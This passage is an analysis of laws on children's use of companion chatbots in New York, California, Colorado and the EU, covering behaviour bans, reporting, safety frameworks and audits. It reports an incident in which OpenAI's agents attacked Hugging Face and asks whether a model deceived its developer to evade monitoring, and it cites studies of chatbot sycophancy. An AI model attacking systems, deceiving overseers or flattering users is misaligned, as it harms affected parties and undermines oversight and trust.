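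Industry groups made this their main practical objection. The Business Council warned that the ban on opinions would cover a tutor that says "I think you did a great job on that answer", and that poorer students who use AI instead of a private tutor would lose the most. CCIA's *S 9051/A 10379* (2026) predicted the loss of special-education tools that use emotional engagement to motivate learners. CCIA also wanted the law to stop at age 13 and thought the ban could push teenagers towards foreign companion apps. Brinsa reports similar objections from Tech:NYC, whose members include Google and Meta.

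The Business Council and CCIA criticised earlier versions of the bill, and some of their complaints no longer apply. CCIA's claim that the bill would "effectively eliminate" adaptive tutoring was also too strong. A tutor can set easier exercises after several wrong answers without claiming to have feelings. But if a pupil tells the tutor about her dyslexia, it may have to ignore that at the next session, which would make it worse at teaching her.

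Supporters reply that children don't keep schoolwork and private life apart. *Advanced AI Chatbots*, a fact sheet from the children's advocacy nonprofit Common Sense Media, argues that a child who moves from homework to personal topics is more likely to take the replies as advice from a trusted friend. It adds that general-purpose chatbots can do the same kinds of harm as companion chatbots and have even more young users. State Senator Kristen Gonzalez, who sponsored the bill, said it put "real guardrails on how chatbots talk to children". Her Assembly counterpart, Alex Bores, called it the country's strongest law against "predatory AI algorithms". The Assembly passed the bill unanimously, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbots For Minors To Face New Restrictions in NY Bill* (2026).

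The supporters' argument is a good reason to cover general-purpose assistants and to stop a company from escaping the law by calling its product a tutor. It is a much weaker reason to ban ordinary praise. Brinsa cites the sponsor's memo on the bill, which describes chatbots that simulate sadness when a child stops using them, so that the child feels guilty and stays. The ban on emotional appeals would cover that behaviour even without the flattery clause.

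The Future of Privacy Forum gives the harder example of a chatbot that tells a child, "I'm proud of you for telling me that." The sentence might help a frightened child keep talking, or it might deepen the child's attachment to the chatbot. California's test of whether praise is "disproportionate to the context" at least lets a court consider what the child had just said.

### One failure in a million replies

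Suppose a chatbot sends 100 replies a month to each of 500,000 New Yorkers whom its operator hasn't shown to be adults. If one in a million of those 50 million replies contains a banned behaviour, the operator should expect 50 breaches a month. One in a million would be an extraordinarily low rate for a behaviour such as flattery.

If failures are independent, the chance of a month without any is *e*^(−λ), where λ is the expected number of failures that month. The table shows how low the failure rate has to be before a month without failures becomes likely. The last column gives the number of test replies, all free of failures, that an operator would need to be about 95% confident that its failure rate is no higher than the one shown.

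| Failure rate | Expected breaches a month | Chance of a clean month | Failure-free test replies needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 5,000 | Effectively zero | 30,000 |
| 1 in 1 million | 50 | Effectively zero | 3 million |
| 1 in 50 million | 1 | 37% | 150 million |
| 1 in 1 billion | 0.05 | 95% | 3 billion |

The operator would need to test as many replies as it sends in five years to show that it will probably get through one month without a breach. Real failures also cluster, because a conversation that has gone wrong once tends to keep going wrong. For a given failure rate, clustering makes months without a breach more common, but it also means more failures in each bad conversation.

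Filtering replies before users see them would reduce breaches but also block some harmless replies. Suppose a filter catches 99% of banned replies and wrongly blocks one harmless reply in a thousand. Breaches would fall from 50 a month to one every two months, but the filter would also block about 50,000 harmless replies a month. That trade-off is clearly worthwhile for encouragement of suicide, but it seems a poor one for flattery, since the blocked replies would include a lot of deserved praise.

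Operators can argue that S9051B bans *providing design features*, and that a stray reply the developers tried to prevent is not a design feature. The words "at any point" support the opposite reading. According to Brinsa, the Future of Privacy Forum considers it uncertain whether one unexpected output could make an operator liable. The attorney general may well ignore isolated replies, but then the standard would be whatever that office tolerates, which operators can't find in the statute.

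### Three alternatives to an absolute ban

SB 1119 requires operators to take "reasonable measures", so whether they comply depends on their precautions. Fifty bad replies a month would be evidence against an operator, but it would have a defence if it had tested its model, monitored conversations and fixed faults promptly. An operator with only five bad replies could still break the law if it had taken no precautions. This is a fairer way to judge a system that nobody fully controls, but it is worse for the family of a child who received a harmful reply, because the company may have done nothing unlawful.

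The Californian list also differs in content. The text published by CalMatters covers commercial pressure, such as presenting a purchase as necessary to continue the relationship, which New York covers only through broader clauses. It also covers attempts to diagnose or treat a child, unless the chatbot is a regulated medical device. It protects age-appropriate information about abuse, neglect and bullying, so operators have less reason to block those subjects. Business groups were somewhat friendlier to this bill. The California Chamber of Commerce's *SB 1119 (Padilla) Companion Chatbots* (2026) opposed the March version unless legislators amended it, but called it "an important step in the right direction".

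Connecticut's law prohibits operators from offering minors a chatbot that is foreseeably capable of harms listed in the law. California's legislature passed a bill with a similar test in 2025, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. In his veto message, quoted in a later analysis of the California Legislature's *AB 1064*, he asked for protections that would not "effectively ban the use of the technology altogether".

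Newsom's worry makes sense if courts read "capable" literally. Almost any general language model can produce harmful text if a user tries hard enough, and an operator that recorded 50 failures last month can foresee more. The Connecticut test would then be stricter than New York's ban, because an operator could break the law before any child received a harmful reply. A court would probably avoid this result by asking how likely harm is in normal use with the operator's safeguards on. That would make the test similar to California's, with the advantage that a regulator could prove a case from test conversations alone.

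The EU wrote the safeguards into the ban itself. Amendments that were in force by late July 2026 added two prohibited practices to Article 5 of the AI Act, and both have applied since 2 December. One concerns AI systems that generate realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, including "nudifier" apps. The other concerns systems that generate child sexual abuse material. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), a law firm's summary, explains that the bans cover systems designed for these purposes. They also cover any system that lacks reasonable, proportionate and effective safeguards, if such output is "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible". (The same amendments postponed the duties on most high-risk systems, including those in Articles 9 and 27, from August 2026 to December 2027.)

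"Reproducible" is a useful word in a law about probabilistic systems. A developer clearly has a fault to fix if one prompt yields a forbidden image nine times out of ten, but a failure that appears once and that testers cannot reproduce is weak evidence of missing safeguards. New York could have used the same wording for explicit content and for encouragement of self-harm. It would work less well for flattery, because testers would first have to agree on whether a reply is flattering.

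### Measuring the banned behaviours

New York's memory rule is probably the easiest of the twelve to check. A tester can mention an illness, return the next day and see whether the chatbot brings it up. Claims to be human or to have feelings are also fairly easy to detect, since a tester can ask the chatbot directly and use a second model to classify its answers.

Testing still has to go beyond single questions. In *Multi-turn Evaluation of Anthropomorphic Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2025), Ibrahim, Akbulut and colleagues used simulated users to look for 14 human-like behaviours, including claims of emotion and attempts to build a relationship. Most of the behaviours appeared only after several turns. An experiment with 1,101 people confirmed that the measured behaviours predicted how human a chatbot seemed to users. An inspector who asked only opening questions would miss many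 breaches of a law that applies "at any point".

Flattery is harder to measure because the same praise can be accurate for one essay and absurd for another. *ELEPHANT* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) avoided this problem by giving 11 models both sides of the same moral conflict, written as each party in turn. In 48% of cases, a model sided with whichever party was speaking, which showed sycophancy without anyone having to decide who deserved support. When giving advice, the models also protected the user's self-image 45 percentage points more often than people did.

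Companies have since replaced the models in both studies, so these rates may not describe the chatbots of late 2026, though the methods still work on new models. The methods measure a tendency across many conversations, which suits a reasonable-measures duty because an operator can show that its rate fell after retraining, or a prosecutor can show that the operator never measured it. They can't establish whether a particular "well done" was flattery, which New York may have to prove. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum told Levy that several of the categories are broadly worded or undefined, which could complicate enforcement.

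The ban on engagement that overrides "safety guardrails" may be the hardest for outsiders to check. Each operator sets its own guardrails, so a tester needs internal documents to know what the chatbot was supposed to refuse. The ban also restricts operators with weak guardrails less, because their chatbots have less to override. The Business Council called the clause circular, and the criticism has some merit.

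### Time and memory limits

Fixed limits avoid most of these problems, because anyone can check them by timing sessions on a child's account. SB 1119 sets default limits of one hour per session and two hours a day. Only a parent can change these limits, and they stay fixed if the child's account isn't linked to a parent's. Memory and push notifications are off by default, and the same rules apply to changing them.

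The limits have obvious gaps. The two-hour daily cap covers all of an operator's companion chatbots together, so a child who uses three companies' apps can chat for six hours a day. The statute sets no minimum break between sessions, so a child could use up both hours with hardly a pause. The cap also applies regardless of what the child is using the chatbot for. A general-purpose assistant that meets the definition of a companion would have to stop helping with exam revision after two hours, and there is no exception for a child in distress when the time runs out.

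No published trial seems to have tested a time cap on children's use of chatbots. The closest evidence on chatbots is a four-week study of 981 adults by Fang, Liu and colleagues, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025). People who used the chatbot more each day reported more loneliness and emotional dependence, and less socialising with other people. However, participants chose how long to chat, so loneliness may have caused the heavy use.

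Experience with other products suggests that the design of a time limit matters more than its length. TikTok gave teenagers a default limit of 60 minutes a day, which they could extend by entering a passcode. According to internal documents that NPR reported on in 2024, the limit reduced average use from about 108.5 minutes a day to 107. SB 1119's limit should reduce use more, because a child can't dismiss it.

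Even compulsory limits can fail. In 2019 China restricted under-18s to 90 minutes of online gaming on most days. In *No evidence that Chinese playtime mandates reduced heavy gaming in one segment of the video games industry* (2023), Zendle, Flick and colleagues examined more than seven billion hours of play and found no credible sign that heavy play became less common. Their data didn't separate children from adults, which could have hidden an effect on children. Even so, the result raises the possibility that children got around the limits with borrowed accounts or false ages, which could undermine California's limits too.

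The evidence for turning memory off is equally indirect. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2025) tested models with and without two weeks of conversation history from 38 people. Models often agreed with users more when they had the history, and stored user profiles produced some of the largest increases. This gives California a reason besides privacy to keep memory off by default, since a chatbot that remembers less may also flatter users less. It doesn't show that children become less attached to a chatbot that forgets them. An operator could test that by comparing children whose parents turn memory on with similar children whose parents leave it off.

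## Reports to regulators and published safety policies

An outsider can time a child's chatbot session, but only the operator knows how many users its chatbot referred to a crisis line last year and how it chose them. Reporting duties are meant to make companies disclose this kind of information. These duties differ considerably in what companies must disclose, and even more in what anyone can do with the information.

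### What chatbot operators must report

SB 243 requires operators to report to California's Office of Suicide Prevention every year from 1 July 2027. Each report must include the number of crisis referrals the operator issued in the previous calendar year, its protocols for detecting and responding to suicidal ideation, and its protocols for stopping the chatbot from discussing suicide. The office must post data from the reports on its website, but the act gives it no power to ask questions, inspect records or fine anyone.

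The report may contain "only the information listed", so an operator can't add the number of users or conversations behind its count. The same section requires operators to measure suicidal ideation with evidence-based methods, but not to report the measurements. SB 1119 seems to have left these rules in place, since its title in LegiScan's *CA SB1119* (2026) mentions an amendment only to the section before this one.

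California also requires operators to publish two documents. They have had to post "details" of their crisis protocols since January 2026. From July 2027, SB 1119 adds a child safety policy. According to the text published by CalMatters, this must give a "high-level description" of how the chatbot's design prevents harm to children and how the operator handles age checks, data, advertising, default settings, crises and the listed behaviours. An operator that bars children must describe its age checks instead. Both kinds of operator must keep the page accurate, but a few paragraphs of general assurances might well meet the "high-level" standard.

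Earlier versions of SB 1119 would have required the attorney general to publish an annual report on operators' audits. The legislature dropped this requirement, so no official has the job of comparing one operator with another. The act does require operators to let third parties report incidents to them, and the attorney general must set up a complaint system by 2028. But operators don't have to publish how many complaints they receive.

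Colorado asks for much more. Under the draft rules from the Colorado Department of Law, the annual report to the attorney general would cover:

- the operator's size, in five tiers from under 500,000 to over 10 million monthly users;
- the number of crisis referrals, the total number of conversations, and the share of referrals that were correct;
- the crisis protocols, in enough detail for the department to evaluate them;
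- how the operator tests those protocols, with the metrics it uses and "their values over time";
- the ages of its users, and how many it first took for adults and later found to be minors, or the reverse;
- reports that a minor saw sexual content, how many the operator confirmed, and how long it took to resolve them.

The department could also demand the records behind any figure, and the operator would have 30 days to produce them. This power may matter more than everything listed above, because it gives operators a reason to calculate their figures properly.

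Colorado's draft rules would let an operator submit another state's report with an appendix covering anything Colorado requires that the other state doesn't. If the operator submitted its California report, nearly all the useful information would be in the appendix. The draft also seems to contain a mistake, since the first report is due by 1 July 2027 but must cover all of calendar year 2027. The department still has time to fix this, and its *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Act Proposed Rules* says that public comments may lead to significant changes.

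### Why a raw count misleads

Washington and Oregon, like California, require operators to report how many referrals they make each year, but no figure to compare that number with. Suppose two operators each have 1,000 users at risk of suicide. Operator A detects 90% of them and reports 900 referrals, while Operator B detects 30% and reports 300. Anyone who reads the two numbers on a state website will probably conclude that A's chatbot attracts, or even produces, three times as many suicidal users as B's. B would look safer even though it missed 700 at-risk users and A missed 100.

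The count also punishes improvement. If B adopted A's detector, it would have to report that its crisis referrals had tripled in a year.

Colorado's extra figures don't solve the problem. Suppose each operator hosts a million conversations, one per user, and A's more sensitive detector also refers 600 people who don't need it, while B's refers 20 such people.

| Measure | Operator A | Operator B | Which looks better |
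|---|---|---|---|
| Referrals | 1,500 | 320 | B |
| Referrals per million conversations | 1,500 | 320 | B |
| Share of referrals that were correct | 60% | 94% | B |
| Share of at-risk users referred | 90% | 30% | A |
| At-risk users missed | 100 | 700 | A |

Colorado's draft would produce the figures in the first three rows, and B does better on all three. Dividing by the number of conversations corrects for an operator's size but not for the quality of its detector, and the accuracy figure favours the stricter detector, as in the earlier crisis detection example. Each operator could choose its own measure of missed cases, so a reader could follow one operator from year to year but not compare two operators.

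The figures on sexual content have the same weakness. An operator must report how many incidents it detected itself, so an operator that searches more thoroughly will report more.

### Figures that would repair the count

The missing denominator is the number of users who were actually at risk. Nobody knows this number exactly, but an operator can estimate it by having trained reviewers read a random sample of the conversations its detector did *not* flag. In 10,000 such conversations, the reviewers should find about one missed user at A and seven at B.

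Those numbers are very small, but they are enough to distinguish A from B. If the reviewers found exactly one and seven, and made no mistakes, the 95% confidence interval for the share of at-risk users detected would run from about 62% to nearly 100% at A, and from about 17% to 52% at B. A larger sample would narrow both ranges.

The drawback is that strangers read private conversations, some of them painful. An operator could remove names and use a second model to pick out the likely cases for people to read, as long as people also read a smaller random sample to check the second model.

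A shared test avoids the privacy problem. If every operator ran the same scripted conversations, each could report the share of at-risk characters it referred to a hotline and the share of other characters it referred by mistake. Both numbers are necessary, because a chatbot that shows a hotline to everybody would score perfectly on the first. A shared test would also keep differences between each app's users from affecting the results, which a sample of real conversations can't do. But risk is easier to recognize in scripted characters than in real teenagers, so I would want evidence from real conversations too.

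SB 243 counts notifications, so a user who receives ten is counted ten times. Reports should also give the number of different people referred and separate the figures by model version. Otherwise, an operator that replaces its model in March and again in September will publish a yearly total that combines three models and does not describe any one of them.

Operators could not include any of this in the official report unless California amended SB 243, but the act does not seem to stop them from publishing it on their own websites.

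### Reports from the companies that train the largest models

Two other laws cover the models that chatbots run on. California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025). New York's counterpart is the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, by the law firm Wiley Rein, Governor Hochul signed the act in December 2025 and an amended version on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. The amendment replaced much of the act's text with text from SB 53.

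Both laws apply to "frontier developers", companies that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The heaviest duties apply to those with annual revenue above $500 million. A small company that builds a companion app on someone else's model will usually have no duties under either law.

The text of SB 53 in AGORA's database of AI laws (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025) requires a large developer to publish and follow a "frontier AI framework". The framework must describe, among other things, how the company sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities, applies safeguards, uses outside assessors, protects its models from theft and responds to incidents. With each new or substantially modified model, the company must also publish a summary of its risk assessments and their results. It may change the framework at any time, but must publish any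 material change and a justification for it within 30 days.

These documents cover catastrophic risk, meaning the risk of a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, and involves weapons, crime committed by a model without human supervision, or a model that evades control. A framework could satisfy both laws without addressing dependence or suicide.

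The two laws still differ in places. The New York State Senate's *S. 8828* requires the framework to describe "in detail" how the company "handles" each subject, while California's law requires a description of how it "approaches" them. According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, New York's regulator can also impose further reporting requirements by rule.

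| Duty | Recipient | What the public sees | What the recipient can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 243 annual report | Office of Suicide Prevention | Data that the office posts | Post it |
| SB 1119 child safety policy | The public | A high-level description | Public prosecutors can sue if it is missing or inaccurate |
| Colorado annual report (draft rules) | Attorney general | The reports, minus trade secrets | Demand supporting records within 30 days |
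| SB 53 framework and model reports | The public | The documents, with redactions | The attorney general can seek civil penalties |
| SB 53 incident reports | Office of Emergency Services | Anonymised yearly totals from 2027 | Pass them to the legislature, the governor or other agencies |
| RAISE Act incident reports | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | Anonymised yearly totals from 2028 | Pass them to other agencies |

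California gives developers 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" after discovering it. New York gives them 72 hours after they determine, or learn enough to reasonably believe, that one has happened. Both states require developers to warn a suitable authority within 24 hours if somebody's life is in imminent danger. Large developers must also send confidential summaries of the risks from models they use internally, normally every three months.

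The definition of an incident is so narrow that it may not cover the most prominent AI incident of 2026. In July, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the attack lasted about two and a half days and involved hundreds of agents. Nobody seems to have been hurt, and the damage was presumably far below $1 billion, so the attack would count only if a model deceived its own developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. The attack may have met that test, but a lawyer could argue either side.

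The complaint also says that OpenAI, by its own account, learned of the incident from Hugging Face days later. Neither state's reporting deadline would have started to run before then, unless OpenAI already had enough facts to trigger New York's. Like Operator B, a developer with poor monitoring discovers fewer incidents and so reports fewer.

The EU AI Act sets a lower threshold for incident reports than California and New York do. Its definition of a serious incident includes one person's death or serious harm to one person's health. A suicide that a chatbot helped cause could therefore qualify under the Act, but it almost certainly wouldn't in either state unless the developer had lost control of the model.

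### Whether publication changes conduct

For years the standard evidence that disclosure works came from restaurant hygiene grades. In 1998 Los Angeles County began giving restaurants letter grades for hygiene and having them display the grades. *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (Jin and Leslie, 2003) compared the county with the rest of California from 1995 to 1999. Inspection scores rose, customers began to respond to grades, and hospital admissions for food-borne illness fell by about 20%. The fall was too large to be explained only by customers moving to cleaner restaurants, so Jin and Leslie concluded that the restaurants had become cleaner.

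The health result did not hold up when Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019) added more hospital data in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*. They found that the largest salmonella outbreak in the state's history had struck southern California shortly before the grades were introduced, so admissions were bound to fall afterwards. The same comparison showed the same "effect" in other southern Californian counties, which had not changed their grading.

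The re-analysis used better data and overturned the finding that publishing grades in Los Angeles made people safer, so that finding can't be cited as proof that publication works. The re-analysis doesn't prove that grades have no effect. Scores did rise, though inspectors may mark more generously when a letter in the window depends on the result.

The evidence from drinking water is more encouraging. *The Impacts of the "Right to Know"* (Bennear and Olmstead, 2008) studied a US rule that required larger water suppliers to mail every customer an annual quality report. In Massachusetts, suppliers subject to the rule cut their total violations by 30% to 44%. The suppliers wrote these reports themselves, as chatbot operators will, but the government had chosen the contaminants and set the limits, and the reports went directly to customers.

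Operators choose what to describe in a child safety policy, and parents have to look for it. SB 1119 requires operators to promote their parental controls with reminders and tutorials. The legislature could have required them to distribute the safety policy the same way and include a few standard figures in it.

### What assessors found in published frameworks

Frontier developers published safety frameworks before any state required it, so researchers have had time to read them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* counts twelve companies that published or updated a framework in 2025.

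*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored twelve frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in safety-critical industries. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that adopted its competitors' best practice on every criterion would have scored only 52%. Almost none of the frameworks quantified the risk the company would tolerate or specified which capabilities would make it pause development.

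The criteria are demanding, and a different panel might have given higher scores. But the 52% figure depends less on the panel's strictness, because it shows that companies could have improved a lot just by doing what some competitor already did.

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scores companies on how much they publish about their models, including data, computing power and use. The average fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. Some of the index's questions had changed, so part of the fall in the average may come from a harder test. Every company faced the same questions, so the change doesn't explain the gap between IBM and the lowest scorers.

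All of this evidence predates SB 53, so it can serve only as a baseline for judging the law. New frameworks should contain more numbers and firmer thresholds than the 2025 ones if the law works as its supporters hope, but they should get vaguer if companies respond mainly to legal risk.

### Unread reports and binding statements

Critics of reporting duties say that nobody reads the reports, and Colorado's budget gives them some support. The Colorado Legislative Council Staff expected the Department of Law to collect, review and publish the reports without new money or staff. Perhaps a few existing employees can read them closely, but the draft rules would require every operator to submit detailed protocols, test metrics and a dozen or so statistics. New York made a better arrangement by requiring frontier developers to pay the operating costs of the office that receives their reports.

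Defenders of reporting duties reply that a report doesn't need many readers, because an employee, a journalist or a prosecutor can compare a company's public statements with what it did. SB 53 builds on this idea by banning materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the company made them reasonably and in good faith. BillTrack50 (2025) puts the maximum civil penalty at $1 million. New York's maximum is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, and a company can incur a penalty there by failing to follow its own framework.

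In February 2026, a watchdog group accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 by releasing its GPT-5.3-Codex model. A description of the law quoted in Fortune (2026) said it lets a company adopt a "safety plan of your choice" as long as the company doesn't violate the plan or lie about it. The group said OpenAI had skipped safeguards that its own framework required for a model so capable at hacking. OpenAI denied this, saying the framework required those safeguards only for models that could also work autonomously for long periods. The attorney general's office would not confirm or deny that it was investigating.

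I find the defenders' reply persuasive, but this dispute shows its weakness. The published framework made the dispute possible, but the disagreement was over how to read a document that OpenAI had written and could rewrite. A company can't breach a threshold it never set, and the 2025 assessment found that most had set very few. Penalizing companies for breaking promises therefore also gives them a reason to promise less. California's wording, "approaches", does little to prevent that, while New York's "in detail" at least gives a regulator some basis for objecting.

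Public statements can also matter outside these laws. In its November lawsuit over the Hugging Face attack, California relies on its unfair competition and nuisance statutes and contrasts OpenAI's assurances of strict control and constant oversight with what the state says happened. An assurance of "constant oversight" is specific enough to be proved false, unlike a general statement such as "we take safety seriously."

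Chatbot operators will soon choose between those two styles in their child safety policies. SB 1119 requires an operator to keep its policy accurate but doesn't expressly require the operator to follow it. Families can't sue under the act over an inaccurate policy, but a prosecutor can, for up to $5,000 per affected child if the violation was negligent and up to $15,000 if it was intentional. The prosecutor would need a statement that could be proved false, such as "our chatbot referred 92% of at-risk users in its latest test", and the act doesn't require operators to publish any statement like that.

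## Risk assessments and independent audits

California's SB 1119 requires operators to assess their chatbots and record what they find, but not to publish test results. Large operators must also pay an outside auditor to check that they complied. The EU imposes comparable duties on some other AI systems. These duties all depend on companies looking for problems that may be expensive to fix. Regulators have already tried this approach with factories, employers and online platforms, with mixed results.

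### California's risk assessment

In the text published by CalMatters, SB 1119 defines four "covered harms" to children: foreseeable physical or financial harm, severe and foreseeable psychological or emotional harm, highly offensive intrusions on privacy rights, and unlawful discrimination. From 1 July 2027, an operator that admits children must take these steps before it releases a new or substantially modified chatbot:

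1. Assess the chatbot's design, configuration and operation, and summarise the results of "any evaluation" of each covered harm.
2. Describe its methods at a high level, citing the public benchmarks and research it consulted and naming any child safety experts who helped it develop new tests.
3. Describe any tests that don't rely on public benchmarks, or justify having run none.
4. Take and document measures that "reasonably mitigate" the risks it identified.

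The third step requires an operator that runs only public benchmarks to explain why, although nobody has to accept the explanation. Developers can train a model to pass public benchmarks, and these benchmarks are unlikely to cover a feature that only one company offers.

The act doesn't specify which tests to run, how many conversations to include or what result should stop a release. An operator that barely evaluated one of the harms could argue that it had little to summarise, but a court would probably find that its assessment didn't meet the act's requirement to be "comprehensive".

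Suppose an operator tests a planned voice mode for its chatbot with 200 families and finds that children who talk to the chatbot at bedtime sleep 40 minutes less. None of the fourteen behaviours listed in SB 1119 covers lost sleep, so only the risk assessment would catch the problem. If the lost sleep amounts to a covered harm, the operator must reasonably mitigate it, perhaps by turning the voice mode off at night. But if the operator had tested only scripted conversations, it would not have discovered the lost sleep and so would not have had to mitigate it.

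An operator that bars children doesn't have to do the assessment. A chatbot already on the market on 1 July 2027 also seems to need none until its operator substantially modifies it, because the legislature removed wording that would have required an assessment by that date. Most operators update their models so often that this delay should be short.

The legislature also removed a list of what operators had to examine. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1119* (2026), which analyzes the bill as it stood in April, describes a yearly assessment that had to cover the likelihood of harm, differences between age groups and children's known vulnerabilities. The draft also required "empirical data from actual use". The California Chamber of Commerce correctly objected that a new chatbot has no such data. But a modified chatbot usually has plenty, and the final act lets its operator replace the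 model without examining that data.

### California's audits

Audits appeared in California's chatbot legislation a year before SB 1119. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 243* (2025) shows that in July 2025 the bill required regular independent audits and a public summary of the results. Legislators removed both requirements before passing it.

SB 1119 restored the audits on a slower timetable. An operator needs its first audit by 1 January 2029 or before it first offers the chatbot to the public, whichever is later, and another every two years. After the first audit, it also needs one before releasing a substantial modification if its own risk assessment shows an increased risk to children. This gives the operator a strong reason to conclude that the risk hasn't increased, since it then avoids the cost and delay of an extra audit.

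The auditor must report whether the operator "has established and adhered to policies and practices" that comply with the act. The report covers the operator's mitigations, its tests of whether they worked, any material deviations from the act, and whether the senior staff in charge have real authority. The operator must give the auditor the necessary documents. The act doesn't require the auditor to test the chatbot, so an auditor could approve an operator that keeps good records of weak tests.

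The operator receives the full report and writes both summaries itself, one for the attorney general within 30 business days and one for its website within 90 days. A company officer must attest that the attorney general's summary is accurate, though not under penalty of perjury. The attorney general needs cause to demand the full report, but the best evidence of cause may be in that report, so the office will often have to rely on complaints, lawsuits or a summary in which the operator admits to a problem.

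| | SB 1119 in April 2026 | SB 1119 as enacted |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | Every year | Before each new or substantially modified release |
| Audit | Every year | Every two years, and before some riskier updates |
| Detailed audit rules | Set by the attorney general | Mostly in a separate act, AB 1405 |
| What the attorney general receives | The full report | A summary, and the full report for cause |
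| Access for researchers | Audit data, under conditions | None |

At least one of these changes improved the bill, because the enacted duty applies before a risky update reaches children, while a yearly assessment could come months after the update.

SB 1119 contains two versions of its audit section because legislators didn't know whether AB 1405 would also become law. The longer version has its own rules on auditors' independence and requires the lead auditor to certify the results under penalty of perjury. It applies only if AB 1405 does not take effect by 1 January 2027. AB 1405 became law on 9 September 2026, so the shorter version, which has no perjury clause, should apply.

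From 1 January 2029, the replacement rules in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) allow only state-registered auditors to conduct audits that California law requires. A registered auditor may not review its own work or audit a company in which it has an interest that would impair its independence. It may not assign to an audit anyone who, as the client's employee, had a significant role in the work under audit during the previous 12 months. The auditor must disclose in its report what it didn't assess and any material gaps in the evidence. According to CIO Dive, Governor Newsom signed AB 1405 together with SB 813, which sets out how outside organisations can assess AI systems for compliance with state law.

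These rules bind only registered auditors, but the state won't start issuing registration numbers until 1 January 2029, the same day the first audits of existing chatbots are due. An operator that completes its audit in 2028 will apparently use an auditor not yet bound by the detailed independence rules. SB 1119 still requires an "independent third-party auditor", but its shorter version doesn't define independence. An earlier version of AB 1405 also barred auditors from taking a job with a client for 12 months after an audit. The final act bars this only during the audit, so an auditor can go to work for an operator soon after giving it a favourable report.

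The largest gap is that, until 2032, the audit section doesn't apply to operators whose gross revenue was under $500 million in the previous year. This exemption addresses a complaint by the American Innovators Network, recorded in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 2023* (2026), that the parallel Assembly bill would burden startups disproportionately. It probably also covers most dedicated companion apps. For the first four and a half years, the act won't require outside review of exempt companies' risk assessments.

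Researchers could use the exemption to study the effect of audits by running the same safety tests on chatbots from audited and exempt operators. But larger companies also have better models and bigger safety teams, so researchers would learn more by comparing how much each group improved after audits began.

### Three assessment duties in the EU

The EU AI Act gives different assessment duties to the company that builds a high-risk system, the organisation that uses it and the developer of a very capable general-purpose model.

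Article 9 requires the provider of a high-risk system to manage its risks for as long as the system is in use. The provider must identify known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including those from foreseeable misuse. It must update this assessment with what it learns from monitoring the system on the market, and take measures until it can judge the remaining risk acceptable. It must also consider whether the system is likely to harm people under 18. The duty was delayed and will apply to most high-risk systems from December 2027.

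Providers must also test these systems against metrics and thresholds that they set in advance. If a provider decides that its hiring tool must recommend women at no less than 90% of the rate for men, and then measures 82%, the tool fails by the provider's own standard. SB 1119 has no such requirement, so a Californian operator can see its results before it decides what counts as acceptable. However, the EU lets providers certify their own compliance for most high-risk uses, including hiring and credit scoring, without an outside assessor.

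Article 27 requires a fundamental rights impact assessment from some organisations that *use* high-risk systems, mainly public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and companies that use AI to judge creditworthiness or price life and health insurance. Before first use, the organisation describes how it will use the system, for how long and how often, whom the system could harm, how staff will oversee it, and what it will do if something goes wrong. The organisation sends the result to a national authority but doesn't need its approval.

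The user of a system can know things that its provider doesn't. A welfare office, for example, knows how long its caseworkers have to review each decision the software recommends. But Article 27 doesn't require the office to test anything, and it lets the office reuse earlier assessments, including the provider's.

Article 55 covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations falls into this category. The developer must evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including deliberate attempts to make it misbehave, and must assess and mitigate systemic risks. A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, gives developers one way to show that they comply. Developers that sign it must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control; cyberattacks;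 and harmful manipulation. They must also look for other risks, decide in advance what level of risk they would accept, and report to the European Commission's AI Office. Under the code, they should normally also use independent external evaluators.

The operator of an ordinary text-based companion chatbot usually has none of these duties. The Act's high-risk list includes emotion recognition from biometric data, so a companion that infers emotions from a user's voice or face might count as high-risk, while one that infers the same emotions from typed words would not.

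Article 55 applies to whoever trained the underlying model. A small companion app may benefit from that developer's tests, but they are unlikely to cover the app's characters, reminders or paid features. The code's definition of harmful manipulation covers strategic influence over large populations or important decision-makers, not a lonely teenager's attachment to a fictional boyfriend. Widespread emotional dependence isn't one of the four systemic risks named in the code, though a developer could identify it as a further one because the Act's definition of systemic risk includes effects on public health. Of the assessment duties compared here, only California's was written for companion chatbots.

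### Required planning in factories

The best evidence that such duties can change conduct comes from factories. In the 1990s, 14 US states required manufacturing plants to review their use of toxic chemicals and plan reductions, but didn't tell them how much to cut or how. Bennear (2007), in *Are management-based regulations effective?*, compared plants under these laws with other plants, using data on just over 31,000 plants nationwide. Plants that had to plan reduced their toxic releases by more and were more likely to cut pollution at its source, for example by using less of a chemical.

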